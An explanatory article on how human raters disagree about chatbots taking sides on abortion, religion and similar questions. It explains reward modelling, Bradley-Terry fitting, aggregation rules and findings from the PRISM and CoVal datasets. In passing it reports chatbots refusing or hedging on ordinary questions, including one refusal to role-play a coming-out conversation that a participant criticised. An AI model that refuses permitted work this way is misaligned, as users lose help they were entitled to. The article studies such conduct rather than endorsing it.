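# How human raters disagree about AI chatbots taking sides on controversial questions

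## What are raters judging when a chatbot answers a controversial question?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by predicting it. This alone does not determine how a chatbot should answer a question, so companies also train it on human judgements. They pay people, called raters, to read answers and mark the ones they prefer, then adjust the chatbot to produce more answers like those. Some papers call raters annotators or participants.

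Raters often disagree about a chatbot's answers on abortion, immigration or the existence of God. They may disagree about which side is right, whether a chatbot should take a side at all, or both. A rating alone seldom shows which of these disagreements it reflects.

### Five ways to answer one question

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the question "Should abortion be legal?" to sort American raters into two sides before showing them chatbot answers on the subject. Their dataset is called PARETO. A chatbot could respond to the question in at least five ways, shown below with invented examples.

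| Kind of answer | Sample |
|---|---|
| Stated opinion | "Yes. I think abortion should be legal in most cases." |
| One-sided argument | "Abortion should be legal. No government should force a woman to continue a pregnancy, and bans push women towards unsafe procedures." |
| Balanced answer | "Supporters of legal abortion argue that a woman has the right to decide what happens in her own body. Opponents argue that the fetus is a human life and that the law should protect it." |
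| Disclaimer followed by an answer | "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions. Supporters of legal abortion stress a woman's right to decide; opponents stress the life of the fetus." |
| Refusal | "I'd rather not discuss this topic. Can I help with something else?" |

Stating an opinion and writing a one-sided argument both count as stance-taking because each supports one side, but only the stated opinion is presented as the chatbot's own view. Anthropic makes this distinction in the constitution it wrote for its chatbot, Claude. A sincere assertion is a first-person claim that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both parties know is not a direct expression of the speaker's own view, as when a user asks for a persuasive essay. The same paragraph about abortion can be either, depending on the request, so a rater who skims the request may well score the two alike.

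After a disclaimer, a chatbot may give a full answer or very little. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, includes a borderline case. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the model may reply that it has no opinions on that but can present varying perspectives, and then ask why the user wants to know. OpenAI marks this reply as acceptable, but a rater who wanted the perspectives straight away could reasonably call it a dodge.

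On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, OpenAI generally wants its model to give context and differing views without taking a stance. The exception is fundamental violations of human rights such as slavery, which the model should clearly call wrong. The model should also argue for one side when a user requests that, and it should not avoid a topic merely because it is controversial. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a revision of the Model Spec on August 18, 2026, and list no change to these rules. Anthropic asks Claude for "professional reticence", which means Claude may discuss the arguments about abortion but by default keeps any opinion of its own to itself. Studies could test whether raters would choose the same defaults as these companies.

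### What a low score leaves open

In this invented example, four raters score three answers from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect). Anna and Ben want a chatbot to give a straight answer, while Carla and David want it to stay out of the argument.

| Rater | Own view of abortion | "Yes, I think it should be legal" | "No, I think it should be illegal" | Balanced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | should be legal | 5 | 1 | 3 |
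| Ben | should be illegal | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Carla | should be legal | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| David | should be illegal | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Ben and Carla both give the pro-legal opinion a 1. Ben disagrees with the chatbot on the issue, while Carla agrees with the opinion but objects to a chatbot taking sides. David may well have both complaints, but he cannot show that on this scale. Anyone who sees only the scores for that one answer cannot tell these raters apart. This matters because the remedies conflict. Switching to the opposite opinion would please Ben, but Carla would still object to the chatbot taking a side.

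Having Ben and Carla also rate the mirror-image opinion distinguishes them. Carla's and David's scores are identical throughout, so only a direct question about abortion can distinguish those two. Stray and colleagues asked participants for their position on each issue and included answers from both sides, but each participant read only one answer per issue. Their data can therefore show how each side as a group responds to a stance, but not whether a particular person who disliked an answer is like Ben or like Carla.

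Their participants' written comments help a little. One participant praised an answer on gun control for stating its position "without trying to sugar-coat it". Another liked an answer on taxing the wealthy because it favoured neither viewpoint. A third disliked a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin". That rater objected to the balance because of a conviction about vouchers. The four raters in the table each apply one rule to every topic, but a real person might want balance on taxes and a plain answer on vouchers.

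Raters may also give a low score for reasons unrelated to politics. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two general-purpose collections of rated answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and over 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an unclear request. In about 20% of the disagreements that the researchers sampled from MultiPref, both answers declined in some way, for instance by giving different rejections of the premise that Latinos are privileged. So even people who agree that a chatbot should decline may dislike how it declines.

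Raters are also sometimes inconsistent. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites an experiment in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Inconsistency probably accounts for some of any split over abortion answers, but a single rating doesn't show how much.

### From ratings to behaviour

Ambiguous or not, the ratings go into training. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out in its standard form:

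1. Raters see a prompt with two or more answers and pick the better one, or else rank or score them. Developers often convert rankings into pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and they can do the same with scores.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They adjust it until the answers that raters preferred tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected.
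3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting behaviour.

In the third step, the reward model scores answers in place of the raters, who may never have seen those prompts or answers. If it learned from ratings about abortion to give lower scores to answers that state an opinion, it may do the same for immigration. Halpern and colleagues add that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward can change the chatbot's behaviour a great deal.

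Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which links rewards to choices. Write r_A and r_B for the rewards of answers A and B. Then:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B - r_A))

If the balanced answer about abortion has a reward of 2 and the refusal has a reward of 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(-1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 raters will prefer the balanced answer. Equal rewards give 0.5. The result depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 12 and 11 would also give about 0.73.

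To fit a reward model, developers search for the rewards that make the raters' choices most probable. For each comparison they compute a penalty, log(1 + exp(-(reward of the preferred answer - reward of the rejected answer))), which is small when the preferred answer already has a much higher reward and large when the rejected answer has the higher reward. They then adjust the model to reduce the total penalty. If 73 of 100 raters picked the balanced answer over the refusal, the total is lowest when the balanced answer's reward is about 1 higher than the refusal's.

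The reward depends on the prompt and the answer, and the formula has no term for the rater, so it assumes that everyone shares a single scale of reward. It treats the preferences of the 27 people who chose the refusal as random variation around that scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states the assumption explicitly: a randomly chosen rater brings some bias to the comparison, and the biases follow the same bell-shaped curve (the standard logistic distribution) whatever the prompt and the answers.

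This is a fair approximation when people want roughly the same thing and judge it imperfectly, and Halpern and colleagues note that the method has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. It is a strange way to describe disagreement about abortion. A figure of 0.73 could come from a crowd in which every rater wavers between the two answers, or from one in which 73 people firmly want one answer and 27 firmly want the other. The fitted rewards are the same in both cases.

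### Majority labels and pooled comparisons

People often say that a chatbot learns from a "majority vote" of its raters. The phrase covers two procedures that treat a split differently.

In safety labelling, it is common for several raters to judge the same item, for example whether an answer is harmful, and for developers to keep the label that most of them chose. The result is a majority label. A vote of six to four leaves the same record as a vote of ten to nil. (DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, keeps the individual votes.)

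In preference training, developers commonly pool comparisons instead, training one reward model on many raters' pairwise choices as if one person had made them all. Often only one person rated each pair, so there are no votes to count. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for example, participants wrote their own prompts and scored the answers themselves. Any majority preference emerges only inside the reward model, as it is trained on different people's choices on similar prompts.

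The division between the two fields is not strict. MultiPref has four raters for each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. Zhang and colleagues describe majority labels as standard practice for reward models trained on such data. They trained some models on majority labels and others on every rater's label to compare the two. Readers therefore cannot tell from the phrase "trained on human preferences" whether a reward model's training data included the minority's choices.

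How developers combine raters' judgments can change which answer ranks highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that favours answers raters tend to prefer to the alternatives on average. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each answer any score, so real systems follow Borda count only roughly. According to Halpern and colleagues, using majority labels leads instead to Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. The two rules pick the same winner when there are only two answers, but can differ when there are three or more. An answer that nearly everyone finds acceptable can then win under Borda count but lose under Copeland's rule to one that a narrow majority prefers.

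### The rater's own view or a written policy

A rater's choice can depend on whether she is asked which answer she prefers or which answer follows the rules. Anna, who wants chatbots to take sides, would choose the pro-legal opinion if a company asked for her preference. If the company instead asked her to apply OpenAI's rule on moral questions, she should choose the balanced answer.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) called rating by one's own views "descriptive" and rating by a set policy "prescriptive". To show the contrast, they had three groups of 20 raters label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another applied detailed written guidelines. A control group judged whether posts met the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition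 as guidance.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement. The detailed guidelines made kappa almost four times as high as it was in the group that rated by their own views. The 20 people given those guidelines had agreed to apply someone else's view of hate speech, and nothing suggests that they had come to share a view themselves. High agreement under a policy is therefore not evidence that raters endorse the policy.

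In the experiment, which used hateful posts rather than chatbot answers, raters given a brief definition disagreed about as much as raters given none. An instruction to "prefer the neutral answer" seems to give similarly little guidance. Raters would still have to decide what neutral means, and they would probably fall back on their own ideas. Even a long policy leaves room for disagreement. OpenAI wants the model to present the strongest arguments for each position and to give each one attention according to how much acceptance and evidence it has. Two conscientious raters on opposite sides of the abortion debate could apply that to the same answer and disagree.

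Policy-based rating suits a company that has already decided how its chatbot should behave. Disagreement among raters is then a sign that someone misread the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. Policy-based rating is poor at showing whether people want that behaviour, because whoever wrote the policy decided how the chatbot should answer before the rating began. Finding out what people want requires ratings based on their own views. Kirk and colleagues collected such ratings without any guidelines on what makes a good answer. Participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software recorded a number from 1 to 100 that they never saw.

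## What do PRISM's ratings show about opinions, disclaimers and refusals?

In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues paid people around the world to talk with 21 chatbots and score their answers. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where researchers hire study participants. All of them filled in a survey, and 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations. The resulting dataset, PRISM, links each of 68,371 scored answers to its prompt, the model that wrote it, and the scorer's age, gender, religion, ethnicity and country.

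Kirk and colleagues did not sort the answers into opinions, balanced answers and refusals, so PRISM provides only indirect evidence about chatbots taking sides, such as stock phrases, a few repeated prompts and differences between models.

### Steering people towards controversy

In the survey, participants rated how important various chatbot behaviours were to them. They also described their own values and wrote instructions for an ideal chatbot, which other researchers coded in 2026. Each participant was then asked to have six conversations. Two could be about anything, and two were meant to be about the participant's values. For the last two, Kirk and colleagues asked for "something controversial or where people would disagree in your community, culture or country". Some participants lost count, so the controversial conversations make up 30% of the total instead of a third.

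The steering produced many opening prompts on controversial topics. The researchers used software to group the opening prompts by topic and found 441 about religion and spirituality, 320 about Israel and Palestine, 158 about abortion and 131 about immigration. US participants brought up abortion more often than people from almost any other region.

Each conversation went as follows:

1. The participant wrote an opening prompt, and up to four models, chosen at random, answered it.
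2. The participant scored each answer from 1 to 100 with the slider.
3. The model with the highest score carried on the conversation. It gave two answers at each later turn, and the participant scored those too.

The researchers told the models to keep to about 50 words, but most models went over, and the average answer had 89. An answer of that length has room for only two or three sentences on each side of the abortion debate, so the scores may not apply to the longer answers people often get from chatbots.

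The third step also gave participants a reason to score strategically. Kirk and colleagues admit that some may have given a "bad" model the top score because an offensive or controversial model would be more interesting to talk to. An opinion on abortion is probably more fun to argue with than a disclaimer, so a high score for the opinion could mean that the participant wanted an argument, not that they thought chatbots in general should have opinions.

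Participants often asked for opinions. "Do you think" was the most common three-word phrase in their prompts, and "As an AI" was the fifth most common in the chatbots' answers.

### The cost of a disclaimer

Kirk and colleagues ran a linear regression on 30,049 answers from the opening turns to estimate how many points higher or lower an answer scored when it had a given feature, holding its other features fixed.

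| Feature of the answer | Estimated change in score |
|---|---|
| Contains a numbered or bulleted list | +7.20 |
| Every extra 100 characters | +2.71 |
| Ends with a question mark | +2.62 |
| Contains a disclaimer phrase | −2.30 |
| Names the model or its maker | −3.64 |
| Contains a refusal phrase | −9.05 |
| Contains line breaks | −10.83 |

Both stock phrases go with lower scores, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.4 to −1.2 for disclaimers and from −11.0 to −7.1 for refusals. But the disclaimer effect is small. On these figures, 85 more characters, or about 15 words, would offset it. Offsetting a refusal would take about 334 more characters, and refusals tend to be short.

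This table is not enough to conclude that a chatbot should drop "As an AI" and answer everything. The researchers detected disclaimers and refusals by searching for phrases, and they give "I don't hold personal opinions" as an example of both. An answer about abortion that opened with those words and then set out both sides fairly would count as a disclaimer and a refusal, and its predicted score would fall by 11.35 points, although it refused nothing. Some of the apparent dislike of refusals may therefore be dislike of balanced answers that begin with a disclaimer.

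The regression also has no term for whether an answer takes a side. It compares answers that contain a disclaimer with all the answers that don't, which include stated opinions, balanced answers and recipes. A negative figure for disclaimers is equally consistent with raters wanting an opinion and with raters wanting the balanced answer without the preamble.

The features listed in the regression account for 5.6% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.056). The refusal effect may still be real, but knowing whether an answer contains a refusal phrase does little to predict the score that a particular person gave it. Kirk and colleagues did not control for the prompt, the model or the participant, and they encourage others to do so. Without those controls, refusals may look bad partly because of the prompts that provoke them. A prompt that one model refuses may draw poor answers from the other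 three as well.

Kirk and colleagues also report that at least one model refused in 9% of conversations, and that in 73% of those, participants gave the top score to a model that had not refused. This is weak evidence that participants minded refusals until someone counts how many models refused in each conversation, which the paper does not report. If one of four models refused, a participant picking at random would choose a model that answered 75% of the time. If two refused, that figure would fall to 50%, so the 73% could still reflect some dislike of refusals.

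Individual scores vary a great deal. One participant asked whether trans women should compete professionally against other women in sport. Two versions of Claude gave identical replies, saying they had no definitive view and there were reasonable arguments on multiple sides. The participant scored them 5 and 6. Another asked whether Donald Trump should go to jail, was told that the chatbot had no personal opinion, and gave scores of 33 and 32. Two others asked which religion is best and got nearly identical replies, which declined to answer and called religion a personal matter. They scored these replies 67 and 90. Four people are too few to generalize from, but their scores show that raters can like some refusals despite an average penalty of nine points.

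### Fourteen people ask whether God exists

When raters score different answers to different prompts, it is unclear whether differences in their scores come from the raters or the questions. A better comparison needs people with different beliefs who ask the same question, and PRISM happens to include one such group. Fourteen participants opened a conversation with "Does God exist?" (ignoring capitalization and typos). Seven were religious and seven were not, and they came from every region in the sample.

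Kirk and colleagues use this group as an example of how people's preferences differ even when the question is the same. They do not report how the seven religious participants' scores compared with those of the other seven. They print scores for only one answer, "yes", from a Google model called flan-t5-xxl. The three participants who saw it scored it 71, 17 and 17.

A believer may have given the 71 and two atheists the 17s, but the paper does not give the three raters' religions. A devout person could also have given a low rating because a one-word answer about God seemed flippant. Someone like Carla, who wants chatbots to stay out of such arguments, would give "yes" a low rating whatever she believed. The label "religious" is also broad here, because the researchers generally counted anyone who named a religion as belonging to it, including people who identify with a faith culturally but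 don't believe in God.

A gap of 54 points also looks less striking next to the scores for a greeting. Eight participants typed "hello" and received "Hello! How can I assist you today?" Their scores for that reply ranged from 21 to 100, a gap of 79 points, even though it has nothing to do with politics or religion.

The researchers found 40 cases in which at least two people scored an identical answer to the same prompt. Many were greetings, and three were about religion. On average, the highest and lowest scores for the same answer were 35 points apart. Some of this gap must come from people using the slider differently, so that one person's 60 means the same as another's 90.

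Researchers can correct for this by rescaling each person's scores around that person's own average, but doing so can also hide real dissatisfaction. Kirk and colleagues imagine one participant who scores two answers 75 and 70 and another who scores them 5 and 20. The second person may simply be a harsh marker, or may come from a community that all 21 models serve badly. In the second case, rescaling would erase the low scores that researchers need to see. Researchers can't tell from the data which explanation is right. If Muslim participants scored every answer about God low, rescaling would make them look as satisfied as everyone else.

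People also disagree with themselves, though apparently less. In 44 cases the same participant scored identical answers to the same prompt, usually because two related models had produced the same text side by side. The average gap was 5.8 points and the median was 1. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched the same data for larger gaps and found 44 other cases, in which one person scored the same answer from the same model between 15 and 90 points apart on different occasions. The search kept only gaps of 15 points or more, so it shows that large reversals happen but not how common they are. Answers shown side by side are also easy to score alike, so the median of 1 point probably overstates how steady people's views are from one conversation to the next.

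### What people said was important

In the survey, Kirk and colleagues asked participants directly how much they agreed, on a scale from 0 to 100, that various behaviours were important in a chatbot.

| It is important that the chatbot... | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| gives helpful and relevant answers | 89.4 | 14.4 |
| gives factual and informative answers | 88.7 | 16.2 |
| writes well and coherently | 86.7 | 16.3 |
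| gives safe answers | 80.2 | 25.2 |
| summarises multiple viewpoints or worldviews | 75.7 | 20.0 |
| reflects my values or cultural perspectives | 54.3 | 26.3 |

Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be helpful, factual and fluent. But besides holding different values, people disagree about whether a chatbot should reflect its user's values. Their answers to that question form something close to a bell curve around the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 26, so roughly two-thirds of people fall between 28 and 80.

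The average for multiple viewpoints is 21 points higher than the average for the participant's own values. This is the closest PRISM comes to measuring support for balanced answers, but it is limited evidence. An answer can summarise several viewpoints and then endorse one, so someone who scores the first item highly may still want an opinion. Participants may also see the items as overlapping. Someone who regards it as a plain fact that abortion kills a child could ask for factual answers, give no importance to "my values", and still be annoyed by an answer that presents this as one view among others.

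Participants' survey responses correlated only weakly with what they later said about the chatbot answers they liked best. In the survey, they rated the importance of matching their values at a middling 54 on average, yet they went on to rate their favourite answers at 74 for reflecting their values or cultural perspective. These numbers don't contradict each other, because the first measures how much a quality matters and the second measures how much of it an answer had. But it's still possible that people care more about agreement when reading an answer than when filling in a form.

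When Kirk and colleagues discuss whose preferences should count, they note a conflict over how models should respond, between participants who prefer "anti-woke" models that argue in a debate and participants who favour neutrality. They do not say how many participants held each view.

### Which models did well on controversial topics

If raters object to reticence, reticent models should do worse on controversial topics than on others. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by turning participants' scores into contests between models. If a participant gave one answer 80 and another 60, the first model won, and scores within five points of each other counted as a tie. They then simulated a person who starts with one model, meets a random challenger, and switches to it with a probability equal to the share of contests the challenger won against the current model. The models this person spends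 the most time with over many rounds rank highest. They used only the 6,669 conversations from participants who had held equal numbers of each conversation type.

Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in the controversial conversations but not in the unguided ones. Anthropic's claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. We would expect this if people disliked models that withheld opinions, since claude-2 was one of the two models that declined to take a view on trans athletes and on Trump. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the two models differ in many other ways, and the rankings do not separate the content of zephyr-7b's answers about abortion from their length or organisation.

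The regional differences are less reliable because some of the groups were small. Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, while llama-7b fell seven places in Asia and mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. Only 60 participants were born in Asia and 118 in Africa. When the researchers drew random groups of 100 people from the whole sample, the results were so noisy that the top ten models were roughly tied. A shift of seven places in a group that size could easily be due to chance. The US group had 338 people, so palm-2's fall is a little more reliable, though models in the middle of the table also moved when the researchers changed only the ranking method. There is no evidence that palm-2's fall was related to how it handled opinions.

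### Letting one group choose for everyone

A company that trains a single chatbot has to rely on some group of raters, and Kirk and colleagues tested how much the choice of group matters. Ideally they would have trained a separate model on each group's ratings. That was too large a project, so they had each group pick a favourite from the existing models and then checked how other people had scored it. For the US, they did it like this:

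1. Draw a panel of raters at random. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole US sample. Others had 100 people who were all men, all white, or all aged 45 or over.
2. Find the model with the highest average score from that panel.
3. Look up how a wider population rated that model. The populations were the whole US sample, everyone who was not male, everyone who was not white, and everyone under 45.
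4. Repeat with new panels to see how good or bad the outcome tends to be.

Small panels more often picked a model that the population liked less. All-male panels did worse for the US sample as a whole than mixed panels of the same size. All-white panels seemed to do better than mixed panels for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not white.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 80% of a population is white. White raters give model A an average of 70 and model B an average of 66, while everyone else gives A 50 and B 64. Across the whole population, A averages 66 and B averages 65.6, so A is slightly better. An all-white panel will reliably pick A. A mixed panel will sometimes pick B, because the two averages are so close that the result depends on which raters are drawn. Judged only by the population average, the all-white panel therefore does slightly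 better, even though the minority rates its choice 14 points lower than the alternative.

When the most popular model in the US sample appeared beside three other models, participants still preferred one of the others more than half the time. It had a 45% chance of getting a participant's top score, well above the 25% expected by luck. That share could only be lower if participants compared it with all 20 rivals.

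Participants chose their own topics, which is a weakness of this experiment and of PRISM as a whole. Kirk and colleagues say the experiment cannot show whether white and non-white participants want different things from the same conversation, or whether they had different conversations and picked the models that were good at those. The groups were also small, though the results for the UK were similar. For stance-taking, the bigger limitation is that the researchers formed panels by gender, ethnicity and age. A panel of only conservatives or only progressives would test more directly whether one side's raters can choose a chatbot that the other side dislikes.

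### Why nobody can run that test on PRISM

The survey's codebook covers age, gender, education, employment, marital status, religion, ethnicity, country and command of English, but has no questions about party, ideology or any political issue, such as abortion or immigration. Kirk and colleagues list political affiliation among the characteristics that future samples should balance. Some prompts reveal the writer's position, such as one saying that abortion kills an innocent baby and that the government should ban it, but most don't. The researchers note that people more often ask for the chatbot's view on abortion than state their own.

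PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so few of them judged answers to the same one. The researchers found 273 groups of closely similar opening prompts, with about four prompts in each. The largest groups under their strictest test of similarity were greetings. In PARETO, people on both sides of an issue judged answers to the same prompts.

PRISM records participants' religion, but the sample has 762 non-religious people and 487 Christians, against only 42 Jews, 31 Muslims and 5 Hindus. Comparing Christians with non-religious people is feasible, but hardly any other comparison is. Region can also mislead, since 94% of the participants from the Middle East are from Israel. All participants had signed up for paid online studies and had to be fluent in English, so the data doesn't include, for example, an Egyptian asking about God in Arabic.

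The models date from 2023. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to individual users, still used PRISM because few datasets link detailed profiles to ratings. It describes the models as frontier models at the time Kirk and colleagues collected the data. Their age matters less for their general quality than for the range of answers they gave. Companies had already trained most of them to behave in certain ways, and participants could score only the answers they saw. If hardly any of the models would call abortion wrong, PRISM cannot show how participants would have rated a chatbot that did.

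*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) used PRISM to examine whose opinions reward models favour, and found statistically significant differences between the models' rewards. The finding is more relevant to what developers build from ratings than to what the raters wanted.

A researcher could learn more about stance-taking from PRISM by labelling the answers by kind, from stated opinion to refusal. The 158 conversations about abortion contain up to 632 opening answers. Each participant scored up to four answers to the same prompt, so the researcher could compare one person's scores on one question, and harsh raters or awkward prompts would not skew the comparison. This would show whether people who asked about abortion tended to score the balanced answer above the opinion. But when a participant scored the opinion lowest, the researcher usually couldn't tell whether that participant disagreed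 with it.

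## What do people ask for when they explain their preferences in their own words?

Kirk and colleagues also asked PRISM's participants to put their wishes into words. Before the conversations, participants imagined giving an AI model principles for every task, and wrote two to five sentences on how it should behave and what it should avoid. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded all 1,500 replies, meaning that they marked which values each reply mentioned. They adapted a published list of human values and recorded whether a reply asked for a value, asked for its opposite, or was mixed or unclear. These are the rows most relevant to controversial questions:

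| Value | Asked for it | Mixed or unclear | Asked for the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Adapting to the user or the situation | 183 | 3 | 17 |
| Several viewpoints or sources | 155 | 0 | 1 |
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users, or being biased | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness was the most requested value, mentioned by 49% of participants, followed by a blend of helpfulness and friendliness at 23%. The replies averaged 40 words and record what came to mind first, so a low figure doesn't mean that few people care about a value. For example, only about 10% of participants asked for several viewpoints or sources, but participants rated this as fairly important when Kirk and colleagues asked them about it directly.

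The counts are also approximate. A second person independently coded a tenth of the replies, and the two coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. This is the two-person relative of Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each coder found a value in 27 of 150 replies. By chance, they would agree on about 70% of the replies, mostly because both left a reply unmarked. With a kappa of 0.49, they would agree on about 85%, but only 16 of the 27 replies each coder marked would be the same. The published 0.49 is an average over all the values, so some rows are probably more reliable than others. A difference of a few percentage points between two rows means little.

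### What "unbiased" can mean

The last row of the table shows that for every person who wanted a chatbot to influence its users, 22 did not want influence or bias. These people did not necessarily all oppose stance-taking, because Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale put two different complaints under that heading. Some participants wanted a chatbot to "leave the decision to the human", which is Carla's position. Others wanted it to be "neutral", "unbiased" or "objective". Ben could ask for that too, because he thinks abortion should be illegal and may well see the pro-legal opinion as biased and the opposite one as common sense.

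Participants named opposing biases. One person complained of a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and another of a "woke/liberal" one. People who agree that a chatbot should be unbiased may still disagree about which answers are biased.

None of the categories covers a chatbot having opinions of its own, though a few replies come close. One participant wanted the chatbot, when it had no definite facts, to warn that what followed was "controversial or just an opinion", so this person seems willing to hear an opinion if it is labeled as one. Another wanted answers that fitted the participant's own religious views. The coders counted that request under adapting to the user, so people who want a chatbot to share their views may not appear in the row about influence and bias.

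Participants were more openly divided over human-like behaviour. Of those who mentioned it, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Supporters mostly asked for warmth and natural conversation, or said they didn't want to talk to a robot, while opponents wanted the chatbot to "maintain a distance". Someone who dislikes robotic replies would probably dislike "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" even if they didn't want the chatbot's opinion about abortion. That dislike alone could explain the small penalty for disclaimers in PRISM's scores.

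Of the people who brought up guardrails, the limits on what a chatbot will say, 65% supported them and 23% opposed them. Supporters wanted to prevent harm, while opponents spoke of "censorship" and "watered down" answers, and several attacked political correctness. But dislike of refusals isn't limited to one political camp. One critic was frustrated that a chatbot had refused to role-play coming out to a transphobic parent.

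### What "truthful" can mean

Most people who asked for truth wrote only a word or two, such as "factual" or "accurate". The longer replies show that people meant different things by it. Suppose a user asks whether immigration lowers wages, and most economists agree on the answer but a minority dissents.

- Some participants wanted to hear from "all sides" and draw their own conclusions. They would want the dissenters included, and one person asked for multiple worldviews "represented with equal weight".
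- Others wanted reliable sources, preferably "the consensus of groups of experts". They would want the majority finding stated as the answer, with the dissent kept short.
- Others wanted knowledge even if it was "unpopular", or told the chatbot to reject political correctness where it "hinders knowledge". They might suspect that the experts were avoiding an awkward result.

All these people would tick a box marked "truthful", but a balanced answer would fully satisfy only those who wanted all sides. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale do not count how many people held each view. They point out that a request for facts, taken literally, leaves out ideas, opinions and theories. These make up most of the abortion debate. Facts about fetal development matter, but they don't settle whether a woman's right to decide outweighs a fetus's claim to protection.

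People who ask for truthful answers don't always choose them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 answers with factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases the participant picked the answer with the most mistakes. Another participant asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and treated the correct replies as propaganda. The sample is far too small to estimate how often this happens, but it shows why people who say in a survey that they prefer "truthful" answers may not rate those answers higher.

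### By default or on request

Many replies give a rule with an exception, such as that a chatbot should not use aggressive language "unless expressly requested" or should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". For abortion, such a rule might mean a balanced answer to a plain question but a one-sided essay for a user who wants one. There is no count of how many participants included this kind of exception.

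Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that pairwise comparisons cannot capture these distinctions, but this seems too strong. A reward model takes the prompt into account, so it can learn to favour a balanced answer to "Should abortion be legal?" and a one-sided answer to "Write a speech against abortion", provided that raters have compared answers to both. But the comparisons don't include the rule for when each kind of answer is better, so the model has to infer it from many examples. If raters draw the line in different places, pooling their choices hides that.

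### Rating the criteria as well as the answers

The PRISM replies describe chatbots in general, so nobody can say which answer about immigration or abortion a given participant had in mind. OpenAI collected reasons for specific answers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, and for each prompt they did the following:

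1. They ranked four answers, which AI models had written to reflect different opinions on how best to respond.
2. They explained their choices, in their native language if they liked.
3. They rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive number meant "do this", a negative number meant "avoid this", and the size showed how much the person cared.
4. They could add criteria of their own and rate those too.

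In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the results into a public dataset. After they removed unusable material, it contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria (about 15 per prompt), which they call rubric items.

This design can distinguish Ben from Carla. Both would rank the pro-legal opinion last, but Carla would give "take a clear side" a −10, while Ben, who wants a straight answer, would give it a positive number. The ready-made criteria may have suggested preferences that people wouldn't have thought of on their own, as Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge. The prompts were synthetic, so the results show how people react to questions that OpenAI chose, not what they bring up themselves.

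### Would universal basic income help the economy?

One of the prompts asks whether universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, would help the US economy. It has 13 rubric items. Four of them concern whether the answer should take a side:

| Rubric item, shortened | Sign of the average rating |
|---|---|
| Give arguments for and against, so that users can reach their own conclusion | + |
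| Give thorough information on the positives and negatives "in order to come to its conclusion" | + |
| Stay neutral unless the evidence either way is overwhelming | + |
| Take a clear, one-sided stance instead of giving a purely balanced summary | − |

The three items with a plus sign describe different preferences. An answer could lay out both sides and then conclude that the payment would probably help. That fits the second item, but it leaves users less room to reach their own conclusion, and it violates the third unless the evidence is overwhelming. Many kinds of answer fall between balanced and one-sided, and participants evidently wanted several of them.

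The minus sign on the last item means only that the average rating was below zero. If ten people rated it −6 and six rated it +6, the average would be −1.5. It could also be −1.5 if all 16 mildly disliked one-sided answers. Hitzig and colleagues released the underlying ratings, so researchers can tell these cases apart.

A plus sign may also reflect only one person's rating. Participants did not see each other's additions, so only the person who added an item rated it. The published example does not mark which items were added, so the request to stay neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming could have a plus sign because one person rated it positively.

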